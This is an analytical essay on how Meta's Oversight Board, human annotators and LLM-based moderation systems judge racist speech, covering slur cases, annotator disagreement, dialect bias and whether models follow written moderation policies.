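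In this case, a post criticizing inequality in South Africa was removed under a rule adapted to that country. The author was apparently a Black South African addressing other South Africans, and everyone who reacted to, commented on or shared the post had an account in the country. Even knowing the slur's local meaning, the members still had to decide how much the speaker's race and political purpose should count. They couldn't confirm the speaker's race from a profile picture, and they agreed that collecting data on users' perceived race would raise serious privacy concerns.

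The Board contrasted this with an earlier case from India about "kafir", which has one "f" and the same Arabic origin. Facebook had taken the word there to mean "non-believer", and the Board had ordered it to restore the post. A single worldwide list of banned words would misjudge the word in one of these countries. The Board asked Facebook twice how it enforces its separate lists, but still did not understand how the process works in practice. A minority of the Board wanted the company to publish the lists so that users could know the rules. Most members first wanted to learn more, including whether publishing the lists would help people evade the rules.

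Each region's influence is also unclear. When Facebook consulted 62 outside experts and organisations about reclaimed slurs, 30 were from the Middle East, 16 from Europe and only two from Africa. It had consulted South African groups separately about the Afrikaans word in 2019. The Oversight Board may soon say more about slurs. On 2 December 2026, it took up Meta's ban of an Instagram account that had a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascists in its profile picture (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

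### Monkeys and cockroaches

Meta's rule explicitly forbids comparing Black people to apes, and its internal guidance for reviewers lists the monkey emoji as a possible way to do so. But its filters and human reviewers both missed two such comparisons in May 2025.

A Brazilian Facebook user posted a scene from the film *The Hangover* in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. The user labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid", added text about boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football, and captioned the post with a monkey emoji. The meaning is fairly plain to someone who knows that rival fans taunt Black Brazilian players with monkey noises. The post had over 22,000 views. In Ireland, an Instagram user described seeing teenagers shout a racist slur at a Black woman. Someone commented that they wanted the situation to "blow up" and looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street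 with "all the" monkeys, with an emoji in place of the last word. Sixty-two people reported the comment.

A classifier flagged both posts for review. It classified the Brazilian post as harmless and took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently identify the language, which was English. A routing fault sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. When users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board chose the cases.

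In its February 2026 ruling, the Oversight Board held that both posts broke the rule. It asked Meta to audit the data it uses to train its filters for hateful conduct, to keep adding new hateful uses of emojis in all languages, and to watch for them during events such as the World Cup. It also said that Meta should always send posts to reviewers who know the language and the region. These requests are sensible, but Meta would need to find such reviewers. The Board received nine public comments, eight from the United States and Canada and none from Brazil or Ireland, which again suggests how easily a global process misses local voices.

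Banning the emoji would not have worked, because people used it in many ways. The Board reviewed the 150 most popular public posts that used it over a year and found mostly videos of monkeys, pranks and memes. In discussions of Black people, some users meant it as an insult, while others used it to describe racism they had faced. Some who appeared to be Black used it to joke about themselves. Meta said its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to avoid wrongful removals, which protects people joking about themselves but also lets coded abuse through.

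In *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026), Meta promised to implement the Board's recommendations on training data and sporting events "in full". The promise on training data looks weaker in detail. The Board had asked for detailed results of a first audit, but Meta answered that it already updates the data almost daily and would "consider how to share relevant insights" in a confidential report. The Board also wanted Meta to coordinate its rules on hateful conduct and harassment to protect people whom hate campaigns target without naming them. Meta replied that it already did this. In *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins* (June 2026), Board member Julie Owono welcomed the other two commitments but wrote that Meta's answer on coordination fell short of what the Board had meant.

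A Ukrainian case involves the opposite mistake under the same ban on comparing people to animals. In April 2026 a Facebook user in Ukraine posted in Russian about the country's shortage of workers. He ridiculed the public outrage at the idea of recruiting migrants from Africa and blamed bad economic policy for Ukrainians "scattering all over the world like cockroaches". Meta's software removed the post as dehumanising speech and rejected his appeal. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Probe Policies on Migration Commentary in Ukraine Case* (2026), no human looked at the post at any stage.

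The user said he had meant to defend migrants. When the Board asked about the case, Meta's specialists said the removal was an error because the cockroach line described what some Ukrainians were doing, not their inherent qualities. The Board announced the case on 15 September 2026 and had not published a decision by early December.

The software missed a real comparison between Black people and monkeys because it wasn't stated in words, and penalized a sympathetic post because it contained the word "cockroaches". Meta can't correct both mistakes by making the filter stricter or more lenient. A stricter filter might catch the Brazilian video, but it would also remove more posts like the Ukrainian one. To do better at both, a moderator or a model needs context from outside the post, such as what fans shout in Spanish stadiums or what Ukrainians were arguing about that week. The Board has begun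 separate work on whether LLMs can supply that context.

Context doesn't always lead to agreement. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated video) of a Labour councillor in Scotland. In it she appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The councillor reported it, but no human at Meta reviewed her report or her appeal. Meta later told the Board that the video broke no rule, because it accused only some refugees.

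In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the majority read a deepfake of a councillor as an accusation against refugees as a whole and ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech. A minority thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech needs stronger protection. The members disagreed about whom the video insulted, even though they had far more time and information than any moderator. On the same day in September, the Board also ordered the removal of a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

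## Whose judgement is built into the training data?

The annotators who label posts for a classifier often disagree, as the Oversight Board's members do, and they usually see only the text and spend less than a minute on it. Engineers normally want one label per post, so they train the model on the label with the most votes. The classifier therefore learns how most of one set of annotators read the rule.

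### Three votes to two

Suppose five annotators label 1,000 posts as racist or not racist. Two of them belong to the group the posts are about and always vote together.

| Number of posts | The two from the targeted group | The other three | Label the engineers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Racist | Racist | Racist |
| 200 | Racist | Not racist | Not racist |
| 700 | Not racist | Not racist | Not racist |

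The training data now contain 100 posts labelled racist, where the two annotators would have counted 300. A model trained on these labels cannot learn that anyone objected to the 200 posts in the middle row. If it reproduces the labels perfectly, its developer will report 100% accuracy, but by the two annotators' standard it catches a third of the racist posts.

When labels are decided by majority vote, hiring more annotators per post can make the labels more consistent but less likely to reflect the minority's view. Suppose a company draws annotators at random from a large pool, 40% of whom belong to the targeted group. With five annotators per post, members of that group will by chance outnumber the others on about 32% of the posts where the two groups disagree. With 25 annotators per post, that falls to about 15%.

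Majority voting reduces random error. If a post has a right label and each of five annotators independently gets it wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But two annotators who dissent together on the same 200 posts are probably not making independent mistakes, and nobody can check for this pattern once the engineers have discarded the individual votes.

Perspective's labels recorded the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so they kept more information than a majority vote would. If two of five raters did, the label would have been 0.4, though a news site that rejected comments at 0.8 would still have published the comment.

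*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what majority voting removes from HateXplain, a research dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts used for training. In 42.6% of the 950 test posts on which they disagreed, the workers were divided only between hate speech and offensive. The paper concentrates on that distinction. The other 57% may matter more for a filter, because at least one worker labelled each of those posts normal.

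The researchers then trained three versions of the same language model. The first learned the label most annotators chose. The second learned the proportion who chose each label, so a two-to-one vote became two-thirds and one-third. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these to get a single label. The first two models were right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators had agreed and 58% where they had split. The third was right 83% and 55% of the time, respectively.

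Muhumuza and colleagues count this as three failed interventions, although the first is just the usual method. The other two did no better for fairly simple reasons. Averaging 106 outputs amounts to another vote, as the paper acknowledges. The accuracy scores also appear to treat the majority's label as correct, so a model that had learned the minority's view would have scored lower. The experiment therefore doesn't show that minority views are impossible to recover. Some methods let a platform decide whose votes count, but they require information about who the annotators were, which HateXplain lacks.

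When the majority-trained model confused hateful and offensive posts, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the model with separate outputs. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would therefore tend to miss the contested ones.

### African American English

The best-known example of annotators' judgement ending up in a filter concerns African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and about 100,000 tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowd workers were to have labelled it offensive in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the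 second (0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had considered harmless, against 9.0% of the harmless tweets in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of the harmless African American English tweets "abusive", against 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. These were mistakes even by the annotators' own labels, so the classifiers had exaggerated a pattern they learned from people.

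The first classifier was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). Annotators had labelled 77% of that collection offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly everything in the dialect would usually match their labels. A developer who checked only accuracy by dialect might have concluded that the classifier favoured Black users.

Perspective had a similar problem. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%, though speakers of the dialect would understand the first sentence as harmless.

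Sap and colleagues assumed that no dialect is more toxic on average, so the dialect tweets could really have been more offensive. They admitted that testing this assumption would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. To check that the problem didn't come from guessing dialect from words, they also used tweets from people who had reported their own race, and the classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to call a Black author's tweet offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found systematic racial bias in all of them. Two of the three had helped to build the smaller collection that Sap's team criticised.

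The 2019 classifiers were primitive by present standards, so 46.3% is not a guide to the error rate of a filter in 2026. The more lasting result came from an experiment on the annotators, in which Sap's team collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, and another also saw its likely dialect. Sap's team prompted the third to think about the author's likely race. Of the workers who saw only the text, 42.5% said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% of those who saw the dialect and 30.1% of those prompted to think about race.

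About three-quarters of the annotators were white. One interpretation of the results is that many of them did not mean to condemn the dialect but lacked information. Another, which the paper raises as a possibility, is that they guessed what the researchers wanted and tried not to look prejudiced. Either way, the company that writes the annotators' instructions can change the labels substantially without changing the definition of "offensive".

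### Annotators' beliefs about race

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked whether annotators' beliefs predict their labels. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts had anti-Black content, five were in African American English, and five merely contained swear words. The participants also answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

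The higher people scored on that scale, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in these ratings. Participants' race made much less difference. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

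Annotators who scored high on racist beliefs were also slightly more likely to call the posts in African American English racist (a correlation of 0.09). Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the dialect. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, beliefs about race again predicted ratings of anti-Black posts, but more weakly.

One post that the study classifies as anti-Black reads, "I don't get government benefits just for being white." A person who thinks that racial inequality is exaggerated will score high on the study's scale of racist beliefs, and will probably also see the post as a fair complaint. Garcia and Shelby might also disagree about whether the post is racist. To classify the post as anti-Black and the annotators' beliefs as racist, the researchers had to take a position in that debate. Their position is defensible, but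 the results can't be used to prove it because they depend on it.

A company could change its filter's standard by hiring different annotators, even if it left the guidelines alone. The effect may be smaller in commercial work than in this experiment, because participants gave their own opinions, while most companies give annotators a definition to follow. The researchers also checked Perspective. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more closely with the racism ratings of high scorers (0.29) than with those of low scorers (0.17), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they describe that part as a pilot.

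### The same posts in other countries

All of those annotators lived in the United States. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares how people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts, in a dataset called CREHate. After reading a definition and examples, five annotators from each country labelled each post as hate or not, and the majority's answer became that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

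It would be easy to conclude that nationality explains most of this disagreement, but it doesn't. For each post, the researchers also drew two random groups of five from all 25 annotators, ignoring nationality, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts. The average pair of countries agreed on 78.8%. Two mixed panels would therefore have disagreed on about 19% of posts anyway, and coming from different countries added about two percentage points on average and seven for Singapore and South Africa. Chance can hardly explain a gap of seven points, which is more than eight standard deviations below the random average. (The Singaporean annotators came from a different recruitment company, which may account for some of it.)

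Some of the differences look more like missing knowledge than different values. One post was a joke that asks why "they" planted trees in Harlem and answers that it was for free public transport. The majority in four countries called it hateful, but the South Africans did not. Some of them probably didn't know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York, and so missed the comparison with monkeys, although they may instead have a higher tolerance for racist jokes. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for another case, in which the Australians and the British labelled a complaint about "holier than thou" Malays as hateful, while the Singaporeans, who live alongside Malays, did not.

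For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and asked each person to rate 40 English comments for offensiveness. The comments came from Jigsaw's public datasets, and the researchers deliberately included many on which the original raters had disagreed. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group. These groups were religious and sexual minorities, Christians and transgender people, so the result bears on race only by analogy.

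People within a region hardly agreed with each other either. On a scale where 0 is roughly chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, while agreement with people elsewhere ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Grouping people by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values produced higher agreement in one group of annotators (0.18) and lower agreement in others. A platform that replaced its global standard with eight regional ones would still overrule a very large number of people in each region.

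Models can agree more with annotators from some countries than from others. In tests on CREHate, GPT-4 matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean ones 74.7%, and naming the country in the prompt made little difference. Evidence about race is weaker. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with the labels of annotators grouped by race and gender, and concluded that most models were least certain about the labels of non-white annotators. But the effects were small, and on CREHate the models diverged least on labels from non-white men.

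### Carelessness or conviction?

A sceptic could conclude that annotators are doing a bad job. They work fast for modest pay, companies give them vague guidelines, and in D3CODE people from the same region agreed barely more than chance would predict. If poor work fully explains the disagreement, majority voting is the right remedy, and people who say it silences some annotators' values are reading too much into mistakes.

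How much annotators disagree about prejudice can depend on how the question is worded. In a German study of anti-immigrant comments on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) first asked annotators only whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Agreement was very low, at 0.175 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. They then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second round used a different statistic and screened annotators, but a rise that large suggests that much of the original disagreement came from a confusing question.

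Most of the remaining disagreement was about whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, though people agreed fairly well on whether it mentioned them. This is roughly what one would expect if the clearer wording had removed the confusion and left the differences of judgement. But hostility may also be harder to spot, especially in sarcastic comments.

Repeat labelling would test more directly whether annotators disagree because of carelessness. Each annotator labels the same post again some weeks later, when she has probably forgotten her first answer. Suppose everyone has the same view but presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Two annotators will then disagree on 18% of posts, and each will also contradict herself on 18%. If annotators contradict themselves on 18% of posts but contradict each other on 30%, carelessness can't explain the difference. None of the studies described here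 relies on this test, even though it is inexpensive.

Patterns between groups are the next best evidence. Careless annotators should make errors in all directions, and generally strict ones should be strict about everything. Sap's high scorers were more lenient than others towards anti-Black posts and, if anything, harsher towards African American English. Neither carelessness nor general strictness would produce that combination, though the evidence for greater harshness towards African American English is a weak correlation. CREHate's comparison with random groups supports the same conclusion, since careless clicking should not make Australians agree with the British more than with Singaporeans.

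HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or only offensive. In 58% of these pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap is evidence that both people had read the post, but it is weaker than it sounds, because someone who skims a post containing a slur will probably highlight the slur too.

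The disagreement comes partly from confusion, partly from missing background knowledge and partly from differing values, and nobody has measured well how much each contributes. Better questions reduce confusion, and background notes would have helped anyone who missed the reference to Harlem, but neither will settle a disagreement about values.

The majority's judgement can be reliable. In the German study, an independent expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the annotators' answers and agreed with their majority on 88% of them, more often than the annotators agreed with one another. This supports voting, but the evidence would be stronger with several experts of different backgrounds, since an expert who shares the majority's outlook will tend to agree with it.

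### Disagreement inside the targeted group

If outsiders misjudge posts about a group, one remedy is to ask its members. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tried this with 100 posts for each of three reclaimed slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist one. For each word, six to nine people from the community it targets labelled the posts. They judged whether the use was derogatory, whether they would want a filter to report the post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the author were an outsider.

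The annotators showed low agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that works like kappa but allows for more than two judges. Alpha never rose above 0.33 for any question or slur. It was 0.17 on whether a filter should report the n-word when a Black author uses it. For outsiders' use of the word it was slightly below zero, but that figure may mislead, because alpha can fall to around zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

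Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, which they saw as belonging more to gay men. Another, who grew up in Nigeria, heard other slurs more often than the n-word as a child. The annotators' background knowledge also differed. When one tweet mentioned a "lemonade moment", one annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought it was nonsense.

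The sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited it through networks for people who work in AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. They don't claim that it represents anyone else. But a larger and more varied sample seems unlikely to agree more, and the result fits Sap's finding that annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did.

A company that decides to "ask Black users" must therefore still choose which ones to ask and what to do when they disagree. If it takes a vote, some Black annotators will still be outvoted. It will also be asking people to read abuse about themselves for hours. Muhumuza and colleagues favour recruiting from targeted communities, but say that doing so requires proper pay, real consent and mental-health support.

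The group's members still know things that outsiders often miss, and their answers can expose a filter's assumptions even when they disagree with each other. For the n-word posts, Perspective's score differed by an average of only 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report an outsider for writing the post, but by 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author. Perspective scored all of the posts at 0.40 or higher. In effect, it treated everyone who used the word as an outsider, and few Black annotators would choose that rule, however much they disagree on other points.

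### When a model does the labelling

Engineers increasingly get their labels from an LLM, which is cheaper and spares people from reading abuse. Ferrara (2026) used one in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* to study hate in Singapore, where people discuss the same groups in English, Chinese and Malay. A word search found 1.76 million comments from 2025 that mentioned one of eleven groups, such as Muslims, migrant workers or mainland Chinese. The filters and the model picked out 3,323 of these comments as hateful.

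The targets of the hate varied more between languages than the way people expressed it. Ferrara measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when language makes no difference, to 1. It was 0.25 for the group a comment attacked, 0.15 for the kind of threat it described, such as crime or competition for jobs, 0.08 for the moral values it appealed to and 0.07 for its emotions. English comments attacked a wide range of groups, Chinese ones concentrated on local and mainland Chinese people, and Malay ones on religious and sexual minorities. Engineers who train a filter only on English comments would give it few examples of the hostility that matters most to Malay speakers.

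Part of the similarity in expression may come from the method. The same model described all the comments, and it was given machine translations of the Chinese and Malay ones, which could easily reduce differences in tone. It found contempt in 94% to 96% of the hateful comments in each language.

Ferrara also compared eight open models with human labels on 211 deliberately difficult comments. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.42 with the human labels, and the worst reached 0.17. (The paper's abstract can give the impression that 0.42 measures agreement among the models.) Google's Gemma caught 84% of the comments that people had labelled hateful, while a model from the French company Mistral caught 25%. On 89 more typical comments, Phi-4's kappa was 0.91. A developer could truthfully quote either 0.42 or 0.91 for Phi-4, so it matters a great deal whether the test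 comments are typical or disputed.

The financial case for using models to label training data is already strong. In the German study, Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for people to label 3,800 comments and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label nearly 26,000. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better in three out of four comparisons, though the human labels were at some disadvantage because only one person had labelled each training comment. But the researchers scored every classifier against the majority votes of human annotators, so six people, most of them white and all living in Germany, still decided what counted as correct.

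The models' labels also introduced judgements that the annotators had not made. On comments about border control, every LLM setup applied the "anti-immigrant" label far more often than the annotators did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Too few comments were about border control for this to affect the overall scores much. But a filter trained on the models' labels would have been much more likely to remove a post by a user who wanted stricter borders and had nothing against immigrants.

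## Does writing the definition into a prompt settle the matter?

A model that labels posts without detailed instructions can apply a standard that nobody at the platform chose, such as treating support for stricter borders as hostility to immigrants. An obvious remedy is to write the standard into the prompt. The policy team can specify, for example, that support for border control is a legitimate opinion, and it can revise the wording in minutes.

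Writing the definition into a prompt has a serious advantage over training a classifier, because nobody can point to a rule in a model's weights. If a company adds an exception for reclaimed slurs to its prompt and publishes it, critics who find the exception too broad can quote it and object. Staff can also test two rival definitions of racism on the same thousand posts in an afternoon and see where the verdicts differ.

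All of this assumes that the model follows the definition in its prompt, and researchers have tested that assumption in several ways.

### Models made to read any policy

Some developers have trained models for this job. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. It reads a policy and a post together and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. CoPE, the model Karg used to compare platform rules, comes from Zentropi, a company Dave Willner co-founded years after he oversaw Facebook's first long rulebook. CoPE's developers trained it on the same posts under conflicting policies, so that it had to use the policy to get the label right. That is a sensible way to make a model rely less on any definition of hate speech it has already learned, though CoPE still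 mislabeled criticism of immigration policy as hate under some of the rules Karg tried.

Palla and colleagues identify five problems with policy prompts, two of them technical. Staff can't look inside an LLM to see whether it has understood a rule, so they have to compare its verdicts with labels from the human annotators whom the prompt was supposed to replace. The wording and layout of the prompt also matter more than they should. They cite experiments in which bullet points, capital letters or spacing changed a model's performance, and others in which performance fell as the input grew longer, well before it reached the model's limit. Adding careful exceptions for quotation, satire and reclaimed slurs can therefore reduce performance, because it makes the policy longer.

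The other three problems concern people and organisations. A company may start to interpret its policy rigidly, in whatever way the model can handle, and a team might quietly drop an exception that the model keeps getting wrong. Policy staff and engineers, who used to pass work between them, now have to write the prompt together. Unless someone records every edit, it can be hard to find out later who changed the rule and why a post was removed.

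### Do models follow the definition they receive?

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots. They broke these into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristic under attack, the possible consequences and whether hate can be implicit. They then built new definitions from these elements, using identical wording for any element that definitions shared, so that differences in a model's answers would come from the content of the definition. They tested the new definitions on three fairly small models, Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5, using three collections of 3,901 posts each.

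Melis and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision, *P* (the share of flagged posts that are hateful), with recall, *R* (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so a model needs high precision and high recall to score well. The researchers averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts and expressed the result out of 100.

Definitions helped Flan-T5 on all three collections. Llama 3, however, did best on two of the three when the prompt simply asked whether a post was hate speech and defined nothing. On HateCheck, a set of sentences that researchers wrote to expose typical mistakes, it scored 84.8 with no definition and 76.7 with HateCheck's own. (Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 had already seen HateCheck in training.)

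A model that follows its definition faithfully will lose points if that definition differs from the one behind the labels, so a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored it. The fairest comparison is therefore between giving the model no definition and giving it the collection's own, which raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and collection.

Single sentences in the definition sometimes had the intended effect. When the definition stated that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless sentences fell from 35% with no definition to 23%. But it also missed more hate speech in disguised spelling, 29% instead of 21%. Other error rates hardly changed. Llama 3 misjudged 94% of sentences that quote hatred to condemn it, which people often do when they discuss racism. One example is "If you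 say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, ran a larger test with nine models and five main collections of toxic or hateful posts. They first gave each model only the name of the category, such as "toxic", and then added the collection's definition, some labelled examples or both. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and 20.8% of those in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence. Bigger models were not reliably easier to correct. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model corrected 44% of its errors, while a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba corrected 28%.

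Some of these "errors" may be the annotators' fault. If a label records a three-to-two vote, the definition may not show a model why the two were wrong. Still, this seems unlikely to account for two-thirds of the mistakes.

Casanova and colleagues also deliberately gave the models wrong definitions. For instance, they supplied a definition that required an attack on race, religion or a similar trait when the posts' annotators had used a broader one. Narrow definitions made the models flag too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13. The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it would not alert a company that had pasted in the wrong policy.

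The models may have responded readily to definitions yet failed to correct most of their errors because a definition changes how strict a model is more than which kinds of posts it flags. Suppose a filter judges 100 friendly uses of a slur and 100 hostile ones, and flags 80 of the friendly and 90 of the hostile. Staff then add a sentence to the prompt that allows friendly uses. If the model can apply the distinction, it might flag 20 friendly posts and still flag 90 hostile ones. If the sentence only makes it more lenient, it might flag 50 friendly posts and 65 hostile ones. A team that counted only wrongful removals would see them fall from 80 to 50 but miss the 25 additional hostile posts left up. It could have achieved much the same result by raising the threshold for flagging posts.

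Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation was to each collection's definition. The closer it was, the more accurately the model tended to label that collection, with a correlation of 0.41 after they allowed for differences between collections. The correlation stayed positive when the prompt contained the definition. A platform that chooses a model is therefore partly choosing a concept of toxicity, even if it writes its own prompt.

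### Opposite policies for the same tweets

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), three researchers at eBay, avoided some of the difficulty with labels by giving models opposite instructions. In *Alignment Inertia*, they first had Llama 3.1 and Mistral judge 500 tweets without any criteria. They then used a permissive prompt to tell the models to remove only content that "explicitly dehumanizes people" because of a protected characteristic, and to allow slurs used without that intent. Their restrictive prompt banned slurs and anything that could be offensive, and included the instruction "When in doubt, remove."

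The permissive prompt reversed 51% of Llama's removals and 73% of Mistral's. Barreto and colleagues call the remainder "alignment inertia", meaning that earlier training overrode the instruction. The remainder overstates this resistance, because the permissive policy would still remove some of the tweets. The results by type of tweet are more informative. The second column gives the paper's reading of what the permissive policy requires.

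| Label from crowd workers | Permissive policy | Removals that Llama reversed | Removals that Mistral reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Remove | 23% | 55% |
| Offensive | Allow | 67% | 82% |
| Neither | Allow | 75% | 89% |

After a plain instruction to allow merely offensive tweets, Llama still removed a third of those it had removed before. It was also confident, giving its verdict an average probability of 80% across all the removals it kept. Mistral followed the instruction more closely but also released more than half of the hateful tweets. Some of those may not have dehumanised anyone, in which case the policy did allow them. Still, the overall pattern is roughly what one would expect from a model that had become more lenient about everything.

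The tweets come from the smaller of the two collections in which Sap's team linked crowd workers' labels to African American English, so the "offensive" tweets that Llama did not release probably include some harmless ones by Black users.

Barreto and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or further training, on up to 1,500 examples that followed the target policy. They report that this made Llama much worse at following the restrictive policy, since the share of verdicts it changed fell from 48% to 21%. But nearly all the verdicts it failed to change were on tweets labelled neither hateful nor offensive, and the training examples had marked such tweets as acceptable. On offensive tweets, the fine-tuned model changed 79% of its verdicts, not far below the 88% it changed with the prompt alone. Most of the apparent failure therefore looks like the result of following the examples. It also shows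 that a written rule ("anything offensive") and a set of labels can conflict even when the same team produces both.

### Reclaimed slurs

A rule that permits reclaimed slurs is easy to write and hard to apply, which makes it a good test of a policy prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reuses Chance's earlier collection of 300 posts covering three slurs, in which at least five members of the targeted community had labelled each post. It compares the majority's view of whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way with the verdicts of eight LLM systems. Four are general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four are moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard).

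Over all the posts, Cohen's kappa between a system and the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A negative kappa means that two judges agree less often than they would by chance. For the n-word, every score was negative except Llama 3.1's, which was 0.04. The systems did best on the sexist slur. Chance and Chang note that its reclaimed use is widespread among dominant groups too, so models may have been trained on more friendly examples of it, but their data can't establish the cause.

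About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only with a more detailed prompt. (Omni-Moderation's result needs caution. OpenAI's service normally returns scores for fixed categories, and the paper does not explain how it could follow a prompt.)

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not posts, so the result is mainly a reason for platforms to be cautious if they might reuse it. Llama Guard 3's failure is more interesting because its published rule, read naturally, does not cover reclaimed uses. The rule covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for sensitive characteristics, but the model often flagged reclaimed uses anyway and usually put them in the same category, hate, as derogatory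 ones. Llama Guard can accept an outside policy, but Chance and Chang did not try changing the one it had.

They compared two prompts on the systems that took instructions. The first asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. The second defined reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity" by members of the community, and derogatory use as the expression of a low opinion. With the definitions, the F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

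ShieldGemma takes a policy and returns the probability that a post violates it, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient overall. Chance and Chang call the shift uniform, which is a little harsh, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses. Even after the change, ShieldGemma did worse than a program that always answers "reclaimed", which has a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74.

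The models' explanations changed more than their verdicts did. With the second prompt, their explanations used its vocabulary for both reclaimed and derogatory posts. "Reclamatory", a word that appears only in that prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. This is a problem for appeals because a user whose post was removed might receive a fluent explanation in the policy's language even if the policy had not affected the verdict.

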